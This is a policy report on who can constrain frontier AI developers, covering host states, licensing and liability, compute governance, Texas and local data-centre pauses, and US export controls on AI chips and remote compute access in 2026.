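# Who can control frontier AI: states, developers and public demands at home and abroad

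## Frontier AI developers and the ways others can make them act

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and program code, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers are the companies that train them. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Training takes so many specialised chips that few companies can compete, and most of those are American. A small number of executives and directors therefore decide what to build, how quickly and with what precautions, unless someone outside the company can make them choose differently.

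Governments, courts, suppliers, employees, customers and campaigners all try to change what frontier AI developers do. A lever is a means by which one of these outside parties can do so. By late 2026 some developers were asking for outside control. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported on 2 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Their pleas leave open who could impose such limits, and how.

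### Developers, host states and suppliers

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 59 notable AI models from American organisations in 2025 and 35 from Chinese ones. Many of these models are well behind the frontier. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute (computing power) used to train frontier models.

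Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for five American developers in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. Most of the information on which companies rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

| Developer | Host state | Compute used, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | Main source of compute |
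| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | United States | 1,743,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company); head office in London | 1,583,000 | Google's own data centres |
| Anthropic | United States | 1,190,000 | Rented from Google and Amazon, and since 2026 from SpaceXAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States | 996,000 | Meta's own data centres |
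| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | 615,000 | SpaceX's own data centres |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | China | Outside Epoch AI's five | Outside Epoch AI's five |
| Mistral AI | France | Outside Epoch AI's five | Outside Epoch AI's five |

The ranges around these medians are wide. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so outsiders can't be sure that OpenAI led.

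Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies held just over 5%. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

### The stages of a model's life

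Anthropic is a convenient example for tracing frontier AI from the chips it runs on to the harm it can cause, because the company filed a prospectus for its share sale in October 2026 and had to describe what its business depends on.

Developers need chips to build a model, and a government with authority over the chips' designer or manufacturer can forbid their sale. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic named its reliance on TSMC as a significant weakness because an earthquake, a crisis with China or a trade restriction could interrupt supply.

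The chips go into data centres, which need land, electricity and water. Local officials can refuse a building permit or a power connection. Anthropic rents most of its capacity. It has promised Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The companies that rent capacity to Anthropic can refuse to renew its contracts, and several of them sell rival models.

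To train a model, the developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the chips and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOPs, which are arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A state can require developers to report large runs or get permission for them, but checking compliance is hard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or length of training for several of their largest systems, Stanford HAI notes, though outsiders can still estimate the compute.

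AI companies usually use a finished model internally before any customer sees it. This is called internal deployment, and it matters more than it used to because AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Rules on sales do not apply at this stage because nothing has gone on sale. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the policy researcher Helen Toner pointed out that staff could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to an adversary. She proposed that assessors examine each company's most capable models every quarter or so, whether or not a release is near. Amodei has since asked for mandatory risk assessments before training and before internal deployment. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build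 its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Anthropic keeps the weights of its models and lets customers use them over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, and customers can then run the models on their own machines and modify them, as Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* explains. A government can stop either kind of release beforehand. After a release, it can order Anthropic to switch a model off, but no order to the developer of an open-weight model will retrieve the copies already downloaded.

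While a model is in use, customers can take their business elsewhere and states can restrict who may buy. Chip suppliers still matter at this stage because serving customers takes chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and running its products. Once harm has occurred, victims can sue and public authorities can prosecute or fine the developer.

### Four kinds of lever

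Withholding an input means denying a developer something it needs, such as chips, rented computing capacity or electricity. American export rules do this to Chinese developers by restricting the AI chips that Nvidia may sell to China. In late November 2026, members of Congress were negotiating whether to tighten the rules through a defence bill, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

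Setting conditions on conduct or sale means telling the developer what it must do, or whom it may serve, to carry on. In June 2026 Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Fortune, 2026). The company later said that the government had lifted the restriction, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Measures are better classified by their effect on the developer than by the statute behind them, so this one counts as a condition on sale, even though the department used export-control law, which usually serves to withhold inputs.

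Others can make a developer pay after it causes harm. Authors who sued Anthropic for copying their books won a settlement in the Bartz case, and the company paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026, according to an investors' guide, *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Persuasion covers any means of influence that works without legal force or the loss of a supply. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He names no company or practice, and he has a stake in the account being believed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suggests that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic,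 which would give rivals a false idea of what draws recruits.

### Licensing and liability

Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model, so an official judges whether the model is safe enough. Liability leaves that judgement to the developer, who is legally required to pay for any harm it causes.

A government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model, to develop one, or both. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares a licence for wide deployment with the permits already required for aircraft, power stations, drugs and banks. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities. The paper also considers a licence for development, because someone could steal or leak a model before the developer applies to deploy it, in which case a deployment licence may come too late.

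In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether the victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. Their limited ability to pay favors regulation, such as licensing. Suppose that a precaution costs $4 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%, which makes it worth $10 billion to society. A developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected damages by at most $1 billion, or half that if victims have an even chance of winning. Liability alone therefore gives the developer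 no reason to spend the $4 billion.

*Certified Safe* (2024) applies the same reasoning to frontier AI. It adds that victims would struggle to prove negligence because nobody understands the models well. Courts also seldom penalise a firm that follows standard industry practice, so liability gives developers little reason to invent better safeguards. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) criticise the European Union's attempt to prevent harm through advance rules on matters such as data quality. They instead want liability to be the main mechanism, shared between the companies that develop a model and those that use it.

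The argument about bankruptcy is weak for harms like the copying of books, which Anthropic could afford to settle, but strong for a disaster that would cost more than any company's assets. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* reaches a similar conclusion, that neither liability nor regulation reduces risk enough alone and that using both is generally better. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei takes the same view and adds that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from being sued.

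### Host states and states that are only markets

A host state is one where a developer has its legal seat, offices and staff. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco. American authorities can summon its directors, search its premises and enforce a judgment against its property, whether or not it ever puts a model on sale. The federal government and the individual states share this power. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, determines how much of it a state such as California keeps.

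A country where the developer only sells its product controls access to its own market. It can ban the product, or fine the company and collect from the company's money and property there. It can also make access depend on what the developer did at home, such as testing before release. Lawyers call applying one state's law to conduct or companies in another "extraterritorial reach". But the developer can give up the market and continue training, so the force of the threat is limited to what sales in that country are worth to the developer. A country can also matter as a supplier, as Taiwan does, even if it has few customers.

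### Questions to put to any claimed lever

1. Who holds it? Some identifiable body must be able to act. The Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, described in November, would give officials new levers. Until they become law, nobody holds them.

2. Under what authority? It may be a statute, a contract or nothing more than influence, and an official act does not prove a legal power. The US government blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026 on national security grounds. In August a federal court in California ruled the Department of War's designation of the company unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. That ruling came about five months after the blacklisting.

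3. Which stage does it reach? A rule that takes effect on release leaves training and internal deployment alone.

4. How fast does it work? Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, by the account in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, and took it offline three days later. Legislation is far slower: Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, he told readers of his November essay, so a law that takes two years will govern models that nobody has yet trained.

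5. How can the developer respond? It can obey, sue, lobby, leave the market or move its work. It can also obey on paper. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, California's AI safety law, alongside its own safety policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that developers will prepare one submission for the law and another that they mean.

6. What would show that it changed the developer's conduct? The test is what the developer would have done otherwise. Anthropic withdrew two models it had just launched, and gave the government's restriction as the reason, which is good evidence. Its decision in November to put off training a new model by at least six weeks was its own, so no regulator can take credit for it. A developer's support for a new rule is weak evidence too, because the rule may suit its business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who told Tom's Hardware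 that he thinks many of the developers' fears are genuine, also pointed out that cheaper rivals threaten the companies voicing them.

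## Controlling the supply of computing power

Anyone who obtains data, program code or model weights can copy them at almost no cost, but chips have to be manufactured. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so governments have looked to compute as the part of AI development they can most easily count and withhold. Researchers call this approach compute governance. Sastry, Heim and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, set out the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), less than a year after OpenAI released GPT-4.

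### Why a state can govern compute

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power can be controlled. First, large clusters of chips are easy to detect because they draw so much electricity. 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips need more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Second, the holder of a chip can cut off other people's access to it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's at the same time. Third, officials can measure compute by counting chips and reading their specifications, but they have no good way to measure researchers' talent. Fourth, very few companies can make the chips. A published algorithm is much harder to keep from people. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

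A government could use these properties in mild or drastic ways. It could require cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to report any customer who runs a very large job. It could subsidise chips for research in the public interest. Other proposals would alter the chips themselves. A chip might carry a digital licence that a regulator periodically renews, and slow down or stop if the licence lapses. Or several parties might each hold a cryptographic key, so that a very large training run could start only if all of them approved it, much as electronic locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. Sastry and colleagues call the shared key speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which of the measures are desirable. Hackers might take control of a system for shutting down chips remotely. Reports on customers' computing could expose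 private information or trade secrets, and a government that controlled a country's computing power would gain great power over its economy and politics. Sastry and colleagues advise against regulating small-scale computing.

Later work supports the claim that outsiders can count compute, within limits. Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on the company's own figure for its electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's reported spending on renting computers implies a broadly similar number. Counting is harder inside a large company. Outsiders have a fair idea of Google's total compute but not of how Google divides it between Google DeepMind, its cloud customers and its search and advertising systems, so estimates for Google DeepMind vary widely. The Chinese figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* exclude smuggled chips. Even with an accurate count, a regulator would not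 know what the chips were doing. Sastry and colleagues had warned that most data centres also do work unrelated to AI, and that someone would have to monitor them to tell the difference.

### The supply chain

An AI chip depends on companies in several countries before it can train anything.

| Step | What it provides | Leading companies | Host state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
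| Fabrication | The finished processor | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package | SK Hynix and Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Chip design | The plan that the factory follows | Nvidia; Google for its own chips | United States |
| Cloud | Data centres full of chips, for rent | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | United States |
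| Electricity | Power and a connection to the grid | Local utilities and grid operators, none dominant | Wherever the data centre stands |

Lithography has the fewest alternatives. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so no rival could replace them quickly, although Sastry and colleagues mention analysts who think chipmakers could manage with older, much less efficient methods. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung had the rest. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each interrupt the supply with export rules, but their own companies would lose sales.

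Chip design has become less concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip that most developers use. Its chips now provide a little over 60% of all AI compute, which includes compute from other types of chip. Google accounts for much of the difference. It holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that comes from chips it designs itself, called TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Designing its own chips reduces Google's dependence on Nvidia but not on Taiwan, because TSMC manufactures TPUs too.

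### A training run of 10^26 FLOP

Laws that single out the largest models usually define them by the total FLOP of the training run. California's SB 53, for example, uses 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The number of chips this takes depends on their speed and on how long the developer is willing to wait. Suppose that the run lasts 100 days on H100s, that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and that it achieves 40% of that in practice because it spends time waiting for data. The following is arithmetic and does not describe any particular model:

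- 100 days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips together must perform 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6), or about 1.16 × 10^19, operations a second.
- Each chip performs 0.4 × 10^15, or 4 × 10^14, operations a second.
- The run therefore needs (1.16 × 10^19) ÷ (4 × 10^14), or about 29,000 chips.

A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers would need about 37 megawatts, too much to hide in an office building. But that is no longer much for a leading developer. OpenAI had about 60 times as much compute at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with the computing power of some 300,000 H100s, could do the job with a tenth of its capacity.

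A threshold in FLOP is practical because a developer can calculate how much computation training will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. Officials who know how many chips the developer used, and for how long, can also check that its declared total is plausible. The weakness is that the threshold stays fixed while the technology changes.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the number halves every year. After three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, which would take about 3,600 chips for the same 100 days, and the law would no longer apply. Meanwhile, even companies well behind the leading developers would often be training with far more than 10^26 operations, so the law would also cover models that had become ordinary. Sastry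 and colleagues answer that the most capable models of any given year will still need the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving them. That is enough for a regulator who wants to watch the frontier, but it is little help to one who worries about a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon, because that ability takes less compute every year. A specialised model can also be strong in one field with little compute, and Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

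Developers can also improve results by using more compute after training. A model can produce many candidate answers to a question and pick the best, and a small model used this way can match a larger one. Two models with the same training FLOP may therefore differ considerably in capability. A threshold on the final training run also leaves out the compute developers use for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and it noticed the same pattern at other companies. Such a threshold works better as a first filter for deciding which models to examine closely than as a measure of danger.

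### Who owns the compute, and who has none

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), the largest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP, out of a worldwide total of almost $1 trillion.

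Much of this compute is not used for frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers probably used less than half of what was in operation. The rest ran systems such as social media recommendations, smaller companies' models and image generators. A government that restricted all chips would therefore affect many businesses that train no frontier models, which is a reason to prefer rules on particular clusters or customers. Frontier developers' share may grow, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. Epoch AI illustrates this with a scenario, not a forecast, in which the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's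 stock triples, giving them about 80% within five years.

The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that Lehdonvirta, Hawkins and Wu of the University of Oxford found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and virtually none in more than 150 others. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* puts the number at 33, with a handful of sites each in Africa and South America. Governments of countries without data centres cannot limit the supply of computing power by refusing permits for them.

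A government does not necessarily control the data centres in its country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. It gives a first estimate, from public data, that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment value. Those companies are subject to American law as well as local law, so a country can host a data centre and approve its water supply while a foreign government has more say over who may use the chips.

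### Grid connections and the Texas pause

Whoever approves a data centre's connection to the grid can delay it. Sometimes this is a utility company. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* records that AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres until July 2025. In most of Texas, approval comes from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid under the supervision of the Public Utility Commission.

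By August 2026 ERCOT had requests for over 474 gigawatts from more than 1,800 projects, about nine in ten of them data centres. Texas's record peak demand was a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT sorted the list in September and conditionally placed only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top category.

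On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the commission to audit every data centre that was waiting for a connection, and to approve none until they had finished. ERCOT stopped giving permission to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, and suspended Batch Zero, its first joint study of how much power the large projects could have. The order probably did not apply to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A site built only for a 10^26 FLOP run might also avoid ERCOT's pause, because it would need roughly 40 megawatts, including cooling and other overheads, which is well below the cut-off.

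Abbott added a pause on environmental permits on 21 September. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues the permits, had trouble enforcing the pause. In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, and the agency shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. It was issuing permits again by 16 November. SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre at Starbase, its company town, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

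The grid pause was a separate order, and National Law Review found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had ended it, although some news stories reported that Texas had lifted the whole freeze. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them a week later. Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep the projects on hold until lawmakers passed stricter rules. The state had stopped the largest grid approvals on the day of the governor's letter, without any new AI law, and another letter could end the pause.

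### Planning permission and local opposition

City and county governments control land use, and many have passed moratoriums, which are temporary bans on approving new data centres, usually lasting a few months to a year. In a Gallup poll from March 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In Georgia alone, almost 40 local governments had approved a moratorium.

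These bans often leave existing plans untouched. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day moratorium in June that exempts existing projects, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Seattle's one-year pause does affect five proposals, Tom's Hardware reports. States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature passed a ban on large new data centres until October 2027, but the governor vetoed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July that withholds permits from the largest AI data centres until July 2027 unless they pass an environmental and economic review. The legislature had passed a firmer moratorium the month before, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*.

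Estimates of what the opposition has achieved differ widely. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks it, counted 75 projects blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many as in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by local bans at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. The two counts probably measure different things, since a council can reject a single application without passing a ban, and a company can withdraw when it sees a crowd at the hearing. Data Center Watch's figure also combines projects that opponents stopped for good with others that may open late.

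Local opposition is not the only cause of data centre delays. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to half of the data centres due to open worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of limited power and shortages of grid equipment. When a town does refuse a project, the company may build it somewhere else. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, made this argument against moratoriums in an article quoted in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. AI Now Institute, which collects examples of bans for campaigners to follow, also expects refused projects to move elsewhere and concludes that the federal government has to be involved.

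### Subsidies, public computers and emergency powers

Local and state governments also compete for data centres with tax breaks, which they can refuse or attach conditions to. In April 2026 Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first American municipality to require a referendum on any future tax incentive above $10 million for a data centre. OpenAI and Oracle are building a $15 billion campus in the city with a partner, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The rule does not apply to incentives that the city had already granted. Losing a subsidy makes a project more expensive but does not forbid it, and companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year can often pay the difference.

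A state can also buy computers. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers can use it without renting from an American cloud company. OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute at the end of 2025 (calculated by counting each chip as one H100). A public machine of this size lets academics study models and train small ones, but it gives the government no power over OpenAI. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international project to build advanced AI jointly, which would need far more chips and concentrate control of them.

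Emergency production laws give governments broader powers in principle. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US president, as long as Congress keeps it in force, to make companies fill government orders first and to direct scarce materials where national defence needs them. The president could use it to redirect chips or electrical equipment from one buyer to another. President Biden used the act less forcefully in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters, notify the government before a frontier training run and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

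### Effects on the models

Hardly anything in these permits and pauses concerns AI itself. The Texas audit had more than 250 questions. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), Abbott wanted to know about each project's finances, owners, electricity, water and effects on its neighbours. He did not ask which models would run there or how anyone would test them, so a developer could meet all of Texas's requirements and still train the model it had planned. The public will also learn little about individual sites. By 3 December only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they would let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

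Location and timing are easier to influence, but the leading developers can get computing power elsewhere if a project is blocked. Local bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts, which is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 but only 6% of what the industry expects to open in 2027. Developers can also rent existing data centres. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1. A delay could matter to a developer without such alternatives. OpenAI has been roughly quadrupling its compute each year, and a company that planned to grow at that rate but stood still for a year would have a quarter of the compute it had planned.

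A general chip shortage might lead developers to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or look harder for efficient methods. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, but Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

A condition on how chips are used would affect a developer's methods more directly than a limit on where chips can be located. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could be made to require an independent audit of a model before renting out enough compute to deploy it widely, and could cut off a developer that broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues would leave the decision to a regulator, because a cloud company makes money when it agrees to rent out compute. Neither the Texas audit nor the New York review includes such a condition.

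## Using export controls on chips and rented computing power

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The United States uses export controls to keep the best AI chips from developers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence and who gets one. BIS has authority even over chips that never enter the United States. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American technology, American export law applies to the chip, even after someone builds it into a server in another country.

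### From chip to licence

Suppose a supplier wants to sell 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, to a data centre in Malaysia under the rules in force since 19 November 2026.

The supplier first classifies the chip. BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) explains that a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more belongs to the controlled category 3A090.a.

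Next, the supplier looks at the destination. Sellers already needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and BIS added Malaysia and four others in November. The supplier must also consider who will use the chips, because some users trigger a licence requirement wherever they are. For example, a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany needs a licence.

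The supplier then applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a published policy. BIS normally grants applications under a presumption of approval and refuses them under a presumption of denial. The policies below come from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Legal 500.

| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
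| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, or companies based there | Yes | Presumption of denial, but case by case for some slower chips going to China or Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient or its parent company is based in the US | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless BIS has approved every recipient in advance | Presumption of approval |
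| Other countries on the older lists | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| A foreign data centre that gives companies from embargoed places more than 12 million TPP | Yes, in any country | Case by case |
| Elsewhere, for ordinary customers | No | No application |

Before shipping, the supplier must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If it ships without a required licence, BIS can fine it or ban it from exporting, and the Justice Department can prosecute. BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before selling it goods that it could otherwise buy freely. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without public rulemaking, by sending it what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

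### American rules from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for the fastest AI chips going to China. BIS later wrote that the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The first version covered only chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling the H800 in China, a chip that calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data more slowly. BIS closed this gap a year later. Nvidia then designed a much slower chip, the H20.

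In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In April 2025 the Trump administration used an "is informed" letter to extend the licence requirement to the H20, then reversed its position in July.

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS published the most ambitious rule of these years, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences worldwide, sorted countries into tiers and limited how much computing power most of them could import. It also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*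 (2026) formally rescinded it 18 months later, including the control on model weights.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Under the earlier rules, Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad that they could not buy. As the controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres there rented computing power to customers in China over the internet, and this appeared to be legal.

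BIS responded on 16 November 2026 with a rule. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect on publication three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS enforces the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to BIS (2026).

The main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or one of about two dozen other places under a US arms embargo.

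"Knowing" here includes being aware that a forbidden use is highly probable, and a supplier can't protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects the supplier to find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't or can't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The duty extends to customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply when a data centre rents chips to a company outside China that trains models for a Chinese company, or merely provides models to one. A European company that used rented chips to serve Chinese clients might therefore create a licensing problem for its data centre.

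The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Export law covers "transfers" within a foreign country, and BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, even if nobody moves the chip. An operator that bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a large Chinese customer may need its own licence. BIS can hardly observe such changes from Washington, so it relies on suppliers to warn their buyers in writing and on operators to report themselves.

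Data centres that already gave restricted companies a "significant volume" of compute have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that operators must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it, or face unspecified "future export restrictions". The 90-day provision doesn't define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume the same 12 million TPP. Legal 500 note that the rule does not cover what happens to operators that apply in time but get no answer.

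The rule makes an exception for recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and the system must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. A Chinese company could therefore use a large foreign cluster to rank videos but not to run a chatbot. Katten warn that the rule's introduction contradicts itself on this exception. One passage suggests that even operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

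### What 12 million TPP can do

BIS did not convert its threshold into numbers of chips, but National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP of one unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A restricted company can therefore rent up to 757 H100s from a data centre before the operator's supplier needs a licence under this provision. That is very few for training a frontier model. As calculated earlier, a 10^26 FLOP run takes 100 days on about 29,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, so it would take more than ten years on 757.

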